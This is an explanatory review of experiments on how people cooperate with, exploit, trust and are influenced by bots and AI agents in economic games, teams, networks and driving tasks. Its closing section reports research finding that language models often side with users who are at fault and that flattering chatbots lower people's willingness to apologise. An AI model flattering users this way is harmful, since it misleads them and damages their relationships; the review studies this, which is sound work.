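A bot can also make a good impression without a face. People quickly judge one another on warmth (whether someone has good intentions) and competence (whether they can act on them). McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had 501 people play the game Coins with trained software agents. Two players move around a small room picking up coins in their own colour or the other player's. In the original version, a player earns one point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin was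 in their colour.

The agents differed only in how they played. Some played to raise both players' scores and others to raise only their own. Some played steadily, while others made a random move half the time. Participants rated those that played for both scores as warmer and the steady ones as more competent.

In the last of three studies by McKee and colleagues, 301 people played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. They were more likely to stay with an agent that had seemed warm. The odds ratio was 2.1, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of staying to 68 per cent. Perceived competence made no difference. In the two earlier studies, people preferred agents that seemed less competent, which the researchers had not expected. One likely reason is that a selfish partner does more damage if it plays well, and participants did like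 selfish agents better when they played badly.

Warmth ratings partly reflected how well the agent had treated the participant, but they predicted participants' choices better than their scores did. Some participants also felt guilty about taking points from the considerate agents. But wanting to keep a partner did not always mean treating it well, since many students in Wang and colleagues' experiment exploited the persona they liked best.

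### Does a more human-like chatbot get better treatment?

In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 244 people labelled 20 pictures together with a chatbot, for example deciding whether an animal was a cat or an owl. The chatbot got the first 12 right and the last eight wrong. It then apologised and blamed dust, poor cooling and long working hours.

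All participants knew that the chatbot was an AI. Some worked with "Jamie", whose profile picture was a human silhouette, and others with "AI-Bot-002", which had a robot picture. The chatbot either expressed sadness and blamed itself or kept to the facts, with or without emojis.

Each of these three features led people to write more comforting replies, which the researchers scored from 1 to 9. The typical score was about 1.7 with none of the features, meaning that people ignored or dismissed the chatbot's troubles. It was about 4.4 with all three, meaning that they showed mild sympathy, such as telling the chatbot not to worry. One participant wrote that "it seems cruel not to comfort it", while another objected that "it's not alive".

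A comforting message takes almost no effort to write, and the effect on practical help was weaker. Only emotional wording significantly raised people's willingness to help the chatbot with tasks such as correcting a label, from 3.8 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Participants only had to say they were willing. The accountant might reply kindly if the agent on her team sounded upset about the receipts, but still not sort them.

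Li and colleagues attribute the effects of a human identity and emotional wording to empathy, because participants who felt more empathy also offered more support. But they measured empathy after the conversation, so offering support may have increased participants' empathy rather than the reverse.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human likeness affects trust when money is at stake. In the study, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food, again knowing it was an AI. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its response speed, and was warm and curious about the user. The most mechanical version had a robot emoji and gave quick, factual answers.

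People rated the most human-like version of the bot 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale than the comparison version, and they sent it more messages. But in a trust game with real payoffs, they entrusted almost the same amount to both. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the data rule out even a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

The human-like design did not make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent, which may be why it didn't affect trust. That would fit Oudah and colleagues' finding that trust follows perceived agency. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that across more than 2,000 interactions, a language model's competence predicted how much people trusted it but didn't predict how human it seemed. Warmth and an understanding of the user's feelings predicted both.

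Kadambi and colleagues measured the trust people reported, which may not match what they do with money. They found stronger effects in personal conversations, such as ones about relationship advice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues kept to harmless topics, so human likeness could still affect trust when people want medical advice or comfort.

Reported trust also differed between countries in ways the overall result doesn't show. Human-like features raised it in Brazil. In Japan, people reported less trust in a version that had a name, an informal style and a varying speed but little warmth. These differences are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

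### When a bot has a gender

Designers often give bots a gender through a name or voice. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in the United Kingdom play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with partners labelled by gender and as either human or AI.

| Partner's gender | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
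| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

Bazazi and colleagues found that people cooperated most with female partners and least with male ones, whether the partner was human or AI. Overall, people cooperated with AI only 3 percentage points less than with humans, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that giving the AI a gender made it seem more human and so narrowed the gap, but they did not test an AI without a gender label.

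Participants also predicted what each partner would do, so defection out of distrust can be distinguished from exploitation. By the published percentages, people defected out of distrust in 35 per cent of choices with humans and 31 per cent with AI. They exploited humans in 15 per cent of choices and AI in 21 per cent. People therefore take advantage of AI more often, even where total cooperation hardly differs.

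Nearly half of all defections against female partners were exploitation, compared with 18 per cent against male partners. Most of this difference comes from what people expected of their partners. People expected cooperation in about 73 per cent of their predictions about female partners, compared with 40 per cent for male partners. When they expected cooperation, they exploited male and female partners equally often, about 28 per cent of the time.

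These figures combine human and AI partners, but Bazazi and colleagues found similar patterns for both. People thus seem to exploit partners labelled female mainly because they expect them to cooperate, whereas they distrust partners labelled male. Participants exploited female AI most often. The paper's summary reports more distrust of male AI than of male humans, but its detailed results show the most distrust toward male humans.

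### Japan and the United States

Most of this research comes from Western countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the original exploitation experiments with 600 people in Japan. They translated the instructions, kept the stakes similar and compared the results with the earlier American data.

| Decision | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
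|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: repaid as second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

First players trusted the AI equally often in both countries, at nearly 80 per cent. Second players in Japan reciprocated that trust much more often than Americans did. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how Japanese participants treated humans and AI in either game, although they had expected some exploitation of AI in Japan too.

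In the trust game, Japanese second players repaid the AI 10 percentage points less often than a human, but the data are compatible with anything from no gap to a gap of more than 25 points. There is good evidence from this game that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

Guilt followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a human rated theirs at 1.5, while people in Japan felt about as guilty after exploiting an AI as after exploiting a human. Guilt might therefore discourage people in Japan from exploiting an AI, although participants again rated their feelings only after choosing.

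People in Japan might feel guiltier because they are more inclined to believe that a machine can suffer. Karpus and colleagues cite a survey in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to think robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain. Some scholars trace this to animism and to Buddhist ideas that objects can have souls. The explanation fits the finding that people are more generous when they think a machine can feel, but Karpus and colleagues did not ask their participants what they thought the AI could feel.

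Other evidence makes it doubtful that people in Japan are generally fond of machines. In a ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people in Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States gave a chatbot an average of 3.3 out of 5 for human likeness, compared with 4.0 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil. Karpus and colleagues mention a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and Korea viewed robots less positively than people in Western countries did. They offer two other possible explanations. People in Japan may worry about their reputation even with a machine, or they may be quicker to imagine a person who benefits from its earnings. Experimenters could test the second explanation by telling participants in both countries who receives the money.

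A comparison of two countries can't show which explanation is right. Japan and the United States differ in language, economic circumstances and many other ways, any of which could be responsible. The results also don't show a divide between East and West. People in China reportedly find it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than vehicles with human drivers, and the Chinese students in Wang and colleagues' experiment kept fewer agreements with GPT-4 than with each other. Researchers would need to run the same game in many countries to find out which differences matter.

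### Age, experience and personality

The little evidence available doesn't show that generous people treat bots better. Hsieh, Chaudhury and Cross (2023), in *Human–Robot Cooperation in Economic Games*, had 70 people play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with Cozmo, a palm-sized robot. They told participants that Cozmo's memory would be erased if it lost. Cozmo cooperated in half of the rounds, in random order, though 80 per cent of participants thought it was following a strategy.

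Participants who generally cared more about other people's earnings did not cooperate significantly more with Cozmo, and those with negative attitudes to robots did not cooperate significantly less. People who tended to see human qualities in non-human things cooperated more, but this result was only just significant, and Hsieh and colleagues were exploring several possible influences, which makes a chance finding more likely. With 70 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly strong relationships. Because nobody played with a human, it can't show whether any of these traits affects the difference between how much people cooperate with humans and with bots.

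Age may influence how human a bot seems. In the ten-country study, ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness rose with participants' age until roughly their late forties, then fell. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 Cyberball experiment in which, according to its title, the tendency to treat virtual agents as social beings "diminishes among the young". But Karpus and colleagues found no systematic effect of age, religiosity or knowledge of game theory on cooperation with humans or AI in either country.

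Experience with AI has shown little effect so far. In the ten-country study, frequent users of AI found the chatbot no more or less human-like than others did. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, people who had used ChatGPT before reduced their cooperation with it as much as everyone else. Bazazi and colleagues found that attitudes to technology had a weak effect, which disappeared once they took gender into account.

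The evidence is mixed on whether men and women treat bots differently. Women in the British experiment cooperated with humans and AI about equally, at 53 and 52 per cent. Men cooperated with humans 48 per cent of the time and with AI 43 per cent, because they exploited AI more. That gap was only borderline significant, and Karpus and colleagues found no systematic difference between men and women in Japan or the United States.

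## What happens to cooperation when bots join a group?

Adding one bot to a group of several people seems to make little difference to how much the people cooperate. But people contribute less when they believe all their partners are machines. In an experiment with nearly 2,000 participants, only the combination of rewards and punishments closed that gap. Some bots have made groups of people more cooperative, mainly by helping members avoid selfish partners.

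If the accountant ignores the agent's receipts when nobody else is around, only the agent can respond. On a larger team, her reputation is also at stake. The team may have a norm, meaning a rule that most members follow and think others should follow. Colleagues can also sanction her, for example by complaining to her manager, or choose someone else for the next project. These pressures protect a bot only if the rest of the group cares how people treat it.

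### Does helping a bot earn people trust?

In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) tested this in a small society with four roles. A Helper starts with money and either splits it evenly with a Beneficiary, who starts with none, or keeps it all. If the Helper keeps it, a Punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to make the Helper lose half. A Trustor then learns what the Helper or the Punisher did and plays a trust game with that player.

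In the main experiment, with 3,761 people, Trustors were always human, but a bot could take any other role. The researchers measured how much trust a good act earned by taking the share of their money that Trustors sent to players who had done it and subtracting the share they sent to players who had not.

| Behaviour | All human | Bot as Beneficiary | Bot as Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% | n/a |
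| Trust earned by sharing | 54 points | 36 points | 45 points |
| Selfish Helpers who faced punishment | 48% | 27% | 42% |
| Trust earned by punishing | 21 points | 5 points | 19 points |

Helpers shared less with bots than with humans, and trustors were more forgiving when a helper refused to share with a bot. They sent 27 per cent of their money to helpers who had refused a bot, compared with 14 per cent to those who had refused a human. Sharing with a bot improved a helper's reputation almost as much as sharing with a human, with trustors sending 63 per cent and 68 per cent respectively.

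The threat of punishment was too weak to make sharing profitable. Sharing cost a Helper half of their money, while keeping everything cost them an average of 24 per cent if the Beneficiary was human (a 48 per cent chance of losing half) and 13.5 per cent if it was a bot. Any other financial incentive to share had to come from Trustors, and it was a third smaller when the Beneficiary was a bot.

Makovi and colleagues think people share with bots partly to show other people that they can be trusted. Helpers' explanations give this some support. When the Beneficiary was human, 35 per cent of Helpers mentioned impressing Trustors or getting more money from them, compared with 30 per cent when the Beneficiary was a bot. The share who mentioned moral principles fell much more, from 47 to 21 per cent.

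Bots earned less trust than people by sharing, but about as much by punishing (19 points compared with 21). Trustors were also less likely to treat a bot's behaviour as a sign of what it was like. People earned about the same trust for punishing a selfish bot as for punishing a selfish human. They earned much less only when they punished a human for being selfish toward a bot. These results don't match the paper's summary, which says that people earn less trust when they punish bots.

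### Are people unsure which norms apply?

One possible reason for these gaps is that people don't know what others expect of them when a bot is involved. Makovi and colleagues asked another 2,514 people to imagine being Trustors and to guess how many participants thought that Helpers should share or that Punishers should punish. For each additional 10 percentage points of agreement that people assumed, sharing raised trust in Helpers by about 2.6 more points, and punishing raised trust in Punishers by about 1.1 more points. These links are modest, and the one for punishing is only just significant. People also consistently underestimated how many others agreed with the norms.

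Telling people about the agreement had mixed results. In one experiment, researchers invited earlier Trustors back after about a year and told them that 93 per cent of people in another study thought Helpers should share. The trust that bots earned by sharing with humans rose from 44 to 55 points, but the trust that people earned by sharing with bots did not clearly change. In the next experiment, only some Trustors received a similar message. People who shared with bots earned 46 points with the message and 37 without it, but the message had no clear effect on the trust earned by bots that shared with humans.

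The researchers excluded anyone who did not believe the message, about a fifth of those who received it in the second experiment. People who doubt that others agree about sharing may also be less impressed by someone who shares. Excluding them only from the group that received the message could therefore make the message look more effective than it was.

### Rewards and punishments

*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which players could also reward or punish one another. The researchers put 1,988 people into groups of four for 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens, worth 10 cents in total, and the experimenters multiplied the common pot by 1.6. All the players were human, but in some groups everyone believed that the other three were machines.

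Some groups saw only the total contribution, while others saw what each player gave. In some groups, players could also spend 4 tokens to give another player 12 or take 12 away.

| What players could see and do | Machine penalty in tokens out of 20 (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See the total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See each contribution and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See each contribution and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
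| See each contribution and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone or punishments alone raised contributions about equally with supposed humans and supposed machines, so the gap between the two remained. When players had both, the gap was no longer detectable. Compared with players who had only one, they contributed 1.8 tokens more with supposed machines and 1 token less with supposed humans, though the drop could be chance. If the drop is real, it accounts for over a third of the change in the gap, which then shrank partly because people cooperated less with humans.

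Removing the penalty also didn't maximise players' earnings. They earned an average bonus of $4.21 with rewards alone and $3.83 with both rewards and punishment. Four players who always reward each other gain 24 tokens each per round, while four who contribute everything to the common pot gain 12. Once players could also punish, they rewarded supposed humans at 46 per cent of opportunities instead of 73, and supposed machines at 31 per cent instead of 47.

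People used only 2 to 4 per cent of their opportunities to punish, so any effect of punishment probably came from the threat. With rewards alone, players who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing how little they could give and still get rewards. They stopped doing this when their partners could also punish. Makovi and colleagues noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, so this explanation needs a separate test.

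The researchers also recruited people for the different conditions on different days, which is less reliable than assigning everyone at random. The size of the penalty reflects both each person's own reluctance and the influence of other players, because those who held back gave the rest of their group a reason to hold back too.

### One bot among several people

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* describes a public goods game in which each group had three people and one bot. The 236 participants played ten rounds, starting each with 100 tokens, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5. The bot, labelled as either human or AI, gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average from the previous round. Players saw only the total.

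Contributions were only 0.4 tokens lower when people played alongside an AI, and the researchers' test ruled out a difference of 5 tokens or more in either direction. This did not support their prediction that people would contribute less. People gave more if the others had given more in the previous round, and also if they had given more themselves. The AI label also made no detectable difference in a prisoner's dilemma that people played afterwards with a supposed member of their group.

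In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers limit their claim to groups like these, where nobody can tell who gave what. They note that the bot followed a fixed script, players could not talk or punish, and people were in the majority. They do not argue that people see an AI as a moral equal or trust it as much as they trust a human.

Even within those limits, the result is less certain than the test suggests. Contributions were similar whether the bot gave everything or nothing, so people may not have noticed what it did. The researchers chose the 5-token limit after registering their plan. Their analysis also treats participants as independent, although the three people in each group responded to one another. With only about 80 groups, the true margin of error is probably wider.

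### Why pairs and groups give different answers

A person who exploits a bot in a pair hurts no other human, unless the bot is earning money for someone. In a public goods game, she can't keep her contribution from the bot without also keeping it from the people. Suppose she values another person's token at w of her own, as in the earlier trust game, and a bot's at nothing. With a multiplier of 1.5 and four players, each token she contributes costs her 0.625 tokens, after subtracting the share that comes back to her, and gives every other player 0.375. Contributing is worthwhile if

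0.375 × (number of other people) × w ≥ 0.625.

Contributing is worthwhile for a person only if w, the weight they give to each other person's payoff relative to their own, is high enough. It must be at least 0.56 with three other people and 0.83 with two people and a bot. With three bots, no value of w is high enough. This could explain why people contribute less when all their partners are machines. But it would also lead us to expect a smaller drop with a single bot, and the experiment found none. People in groups may therefore pay less attention to who benefits than to what everyone else is giving.

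The experiment with rewards and punishments suggests that having a human majority in the group affects contributions more than whether people can see who gave what. People who believed that all their partners were machines contributed less than people in all-human groups, and the gap was about the same whether they saw only totals or each contribution. People who believed that only one or two of their partners were machines contributed as much as those in all-human groups, although the mixed groups were an exploratory part of the study. In the older experiments where contributions fell by half, participants also played only with computers.

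Each machine may still lower contributions slightly. Three supposed machines lowered them by roughly 3 tokens out of 20, or about 16 per cent of what people had. One machine with a third of that effect would lower them by about 5 tokens out of 100, which is right at the limit of what the experiment with one bot could rule out.

### Choosing between people and bots

Groups also let people choose their partners. A participant choosing between a human and a bot may reveal a slight preference that would not show if she met each separately. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, ran three such experiments with 975 people. In each mixed group, five people chose partners from ten candidates, five people and five bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

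In each round, a chooser with 10 points met two randomly assigned candidates, asked both the same question and read their answers. She could then keep her points or invest them in one candidate, who received 30 points and decided how much to return. Choosers never met the same pair of candidates twice, and everyone was anonymous, so people could learn what bots and humans were generally like but not whether a particular candidate was reliable.

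The bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 from humans, and wrote answers more than twice as long. When the experimenters hid which candidates were bots, choosers expected almost the same return from both, and picked humans 45 per cent of the time and bots 41 per cent. Always picking the longer answer would have led them to the most profitable candidate in 76 per cent of rounds, but even in the second half of the game they found that candidate only 63 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' selfishness to bots.

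In the second experiment, some choosers could see which candidates were bots. In the first two rounds, they picked bots 36 per cent of the time and humans 53 per cent, although they did not expect bots to return less. They may have picked humans out of kindness, because the chosen candidate keeps any money they don't return. In the last five of the ten rounds, the preference reversed, with 54 per cent of choices going to bots and 39 per cent to humans. It also reversed in an 18-round experiment. Disclosure hurt bots only at first, because it also helped people learn that bots returned more.

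When investors could identify the bots, human candidates returned less instead of becoming more generous to win investors back. They therefore kept more each time an investor picked them, but in the longer experiment this no longer made up for losing investors, and their earnings fell in the second half. Because the human candidates were anonymous, one person's generosity mainly improved the reputation of humans in general, which gave each of them a reason to leave the generosity to others.

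However, people could turn down partners and bots could not, so these results do not show whether people would be kinder to bots that could refuse anyone who had treated them badly.

### Bots that help people avoid defectors

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) used bots to give people more control over which other people they dealt with. They placed 1,024 people in networks of 16, each initially linked to four or five others. In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or pay nothing. After each round, players in 5 per cent of pairs had a chance to make or break a link, knowing what the other player had just done.

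In most of the experiment, the researchers added 16 bots to each network and linked each bot to one person. Some bots also offered that person an extra chance to change a link with someone else.

| What the bots offered | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
| A change to a random link | 67% | 68% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 70% | 32% |
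| A chance to cut a link to a defector | 60% | 79% |

Bots that always cooperated or played tit for tat, but never offered people a change of partner, did not stop the decline in cooperation. Random offers to change partners kept cooperation steady, so part of the benefit came from giving people more chances to change partners. Offers to cut links with defectors did more, because they left people with mostly cooperative neighbours, and people cooperated more when a larger share of their neighbours did. Introductions failed because they also connected defectors to cooperators, who then had less reason to keep cooperating.

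The freedom to change links seems to matter. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) arranged 24 people in five fixed network patterns and found that the pattern had no significant effect on average contributions.

Shirado and Christakis also tested a single bot with five links in each of eight further networks. It offered people the chance to drop defectors, and once someone had only cooperative neighbours, it introduced them to another cooperator. Cooperation was clearly higher than in networks without a bot. By the later rounds, the bot was mostly making introductions, which had failed when bots did nothing else. Introductions seem useful once people no longer have defecting neighbours.

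In another test, with 16 bots, people knew which of their neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots, and cooperation still rose. Players who accepted an offer benefited themselves by dropping a person who had not cooperated, a form of ostracism that the bots helped them carry out. The rise in cooperation therefore didn't depend on kindness to the bots, and it doesn't show that people cared about them.

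### Helping people coordinate and talk

Groups can fail to coordinate even when nobody is selfish. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) describes an experiment in which 4,000 people worked on a puzzle in 230 networks of 20 players. Each player chose one of three colours, and the group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. Everyone earned more the faster the group finished, but players could see only their neighbours. A group could therefore get stuck when nobody could improve their own position by changing colour, even though a solution existed.

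In most networks, three bots replaced three of the people. They usually picked the colour that caused the fewest conflicts, but some picked at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers placed them at the centre of the network, at its edge or at random. Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 puzzles within the five-minute limit, in a median time of 232 seconds. Groups with central bots that made 10 per cent random choices solved 17 of 20, in a median of 103 seconds. The random choices created small problems that pushed neighbours to try something new, which also helped people with no direct link to a bot.

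The other eight combinations did not differ significantly from people alone, and with nine comparisons, one may look good by chance. The supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, gives another reason for caution, because groups whose bots were at the edge and behaved most randomly had an even faster median time, 71 seconds, but solved only 14 of 20 puzzles. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) later used a computer model and found that the benefit of random choices depends on how the agents make them and on the population.

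Shirado and Christakis then repeated the most successful version with 340 new people who could see which neighbours were bots. These groups took about 153 seconds, roughly 50 seconds longer than groups that didn't know. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 20 games in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real slowdown from disclosure. People were also more satisfied with bots that never chose at random than with the helpful ones, even though the non-random bots did not speed up the group.

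A robot can also affect how people on a team talk to each other. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 51 groups of three people played a tablet game with NAO, the small humanoid that apologised in Maggioni and Rossignoli's experiment. Each player built a stretch of railway, and the team succeeded in a round only if all four finished. The researchers arranged for every player, including the robot, to fail twice in 30 rounds.

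After each round of a game, a robot made a vulnerable remark, stated a fact about the game or stayed silent, depending on the group. The vulnerable remarks included personal stories, jokes and admissions such as "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round." People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked for 254 seconds each on average, compared with 124 seconds with the factual robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of the extra talk was between the people. They also more often described their groups as positive and fun.

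People split the talking about as evenly in groups with the factual robot as in groups with the vulnerable one, and less evenly in groups with the silent one. A robot that only states facts may be enough to balance a conversation, but getting people to talk more seems to take a robot that says something more personal. Traeger and colleagues combined apologies, stories and jokes, so they can't tell which of these worked. They also measured conversation in a game in which nobody had a reason to be selfish. Talking more in such a game doesn't necessarily make people more generous when helping a teammate means giving something up.

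## Does behaviour toward bots carry over to other people?

People can become less cooperative with each other for at least a few minutes after dealing with a bot, but nobody has yet shown that the effect lasts longer.

Researchers call such an effect spillover, and it could happen through habit. If the accountant gives her agent curt orders all day, she may start speaking to colleagues in the same way. Spillover could also happen through expectations, if hours with an agent that agrees with everything make a colleague's objection seem unreasonable. Bots can also affect how people treat each other without spillover. Her colleagues may think less of her for letting the agent do her work, even if they have never used it.

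### From a bot to a new human partner

Harrell and Traeger ran two preregistered experiments on spillover with 4,171 people in the United States. Participants first played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a program that the researchers described as either a bot or a human. The program always cooperated, always defected, played tit for tat or chose at random. Participants then played ten more rounds with a real person.

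People who had started with a supposed bot cooperated less with the new person than people who had started with a supposed human. The odds ratio was 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second. At those ratios, someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time would cooperate 32 and 43 per cent of the time, respectively. The average drop across all participants is smaller, because some people cooperate or defect almost regardless of their earlier partner.

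The second experiment provides better evidence. In the first, both players in each new pair came from the same condition, so two people who had just played a bot could discourage each other. Those who had played a bot also suspected more often that their new partner wasn't real. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people at random, and this difference in suspicion disappeared.

The drop is unlikely to be just a habit of defecting, because the analysis controls for how often each person had cooperated with the first partner. Harrell and Traeger think people feel less empathy for a bot and that this carries over. Before the second experiment's first game, participants who expected a bot reported less empathy for their partner. By the published figures, this difference accounts for about a third of the later drop. But the researchers did not vary empathy separately, and people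 who feel little empathy for a first partner may be less cooperative with everyone.

Every participant had a first partner, so the experiments also can't show whether playing a bot made people less cooperative or playing a supposed human made them more cooperative. For those who played a bot first, the switch to a person might itself have been unsettling, while the others moved from one supposed human to another.

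The first partner's behaviour also carried over, about as strongly from a bot as from a human. In the second experiment, people whose first partner had played tit for tat initially cooperated more with the new person than people whose first partner had chosen at random (an odds ratio of 1.93). This effect was larger than that of the bot label, so someone coming from a tit-for-tat bot would start out more cooperative than someone coming from a supposed human who chose at random. The benefit was gone by about the fifth round, but the effect of a partner who always defected appeared only around the fourth round and then lasted until the end.

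These bots were only simple programs represented by a picture of a robot. A bot that can talk might have a different effect, since conversation can make people cooperate with a machine as much as they do with other people.

### When the car gives way for the driver

A machine can also change how two people treat each other by taking over part of what they do together. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied this with 150 pairs of people in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. Each person steered a small robotic car over the internet, and the two cars approached each other on a single-lane road. Drivers earned up to $1.50 a round, and more the sooner they reached the far end. A driver who pulled off the road to let the other pass lost three quarters of their speed.

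Over ten rounds, the fair solution is to take turns giving way. Some pairs could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Some cars automatically braked before a collision, swerved at the last moment, or did both. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
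| Braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking left the decision to the drivers but gave them more time to make it. Without messages, it increased the share of rounds in which exactly one driver gave way from 35 to 49 per cent, but did not significantly increase turn-taking. With automatic steering, drivers sped straight at each other and let the cars swerve. They also sent fewer messages, and nobody took turns.

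The payoffs explain much of this. Let b be the value of a clear run and c the cost of pulling off the road. Drivers who take turns earn b one round and b − c the next, an average of b − c/2. Two drivers who both go straight crash and earn nothing without assistance, but with automatic steering they each earn b − c\*, where c\* is the cost of the automatic swerve. If c\* is no greater than c, going straight is at least as good as giving way whatever the other driver does. If c\* is less than c/2, two drivers who both go straight earn more than two who take turns.

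Drivers with automatic steering earned more than any other group, and even more than the pairs who took turns. They probably lost no money by not taking turns, so their behaviour alone is weak evidence that automation weakens a norm. Pairs whose cars had both systems provide better evidence, because their automatic swerve cost more than giving way. They could have earned the most by taking turns, but they rarely did, even when they could send messages. They may have been less concerned about coordinating because they knew they could not crash head-on.

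To see whether reciprocity would return, Shirado and colleagues switched off the steering assistance after five rounds for another 15 pairs. In the remaining five rounds, these drivers did not give way significantly more often than the researchers would have expected with the assistance still on. A further 15 pairs switched from manual driving to automatic steering, and they gave way less almost immediately.

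Shirado and colleagues conclude that the harm persists after the assistance ends. But with 15 pairs and five rounds, the experiment could easily have missed a partial recovery. These pairs had also never driven without assistance, so they had no earlier habit of taking turns to return to. Because everyone kept the same partner, the result doesn't show that drivers would treat a new person differently.

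*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared physical robot cars with virtual ones in a later experiment with 120 pairs. The physical setting encouraged people to communicate and reciprocate, but the self-interest that came with automatic steering outweighed this benefit.

### Sharing after working with robots

Robots on a factory line did not make workers less generous to each other in a small experiment (Gorny and colleagues, 2023, *Prosocial behavior among human workers in robot-augmented production teams*). At a training factory in Karlsruhe, 48 people worked in pairs for ten minutes, assembling parts for electric motors, with one person at the start of the line and the other at the end. For half the teams, two robots did the middle step in view of the workers. For the other half, the robots were switched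 off and hidden, and an experimenter supplied the parts after the same delay.

Afterwards, each worker could give some or all of their earnings to their teammate, or take up to half of the teammate's. Gorny and colleagues expected more giving in teams with robots, because working beside a machine might make the two humans feel more like a group. Workers in those teams transferred 10.6 percentage points more of their earnings on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Ten of the 24 workers in teams with robots gave money and six took some, while in the other teams seven gave and nine took.

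These results could easily be due to chance. The experiment had less than a 50% probability of detecting an effect of the size it found, so it can't rule out a change in either direction. Gorny and colleagues also tested whether people place less value on what they earn when a robot has helped, by asking what price they would accept for a chocolate bar they had earned. They found no significant difference.

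The robots may have affected how workers assigned blame. Gorny and colleagues asked workers who was responsible for the team not producing more. When robots ran the middle station, workers put more of the responsibility on their teammate relative to that station. They did not use the robots as scapegoats, and blaming teammates more could cause friction over a longer period.

### Flattering chatbots and apologies

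People increasingly ask chatbots for advice about their relationships, and a chatbot that takes their side can make them less willing to reconcile with the other person. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had voted that the writer was at fault, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

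Two preregistered experiments then tested the effect on people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot.

| Change with the flattering AI, on a 7-point scale | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
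|---|---|---|
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, putting things right or changing one's behaviour. The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which is closer to how they use chatbots. Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This may be why the chatbot made people less willing to apologise, though the researchers did not test that explanation directly.

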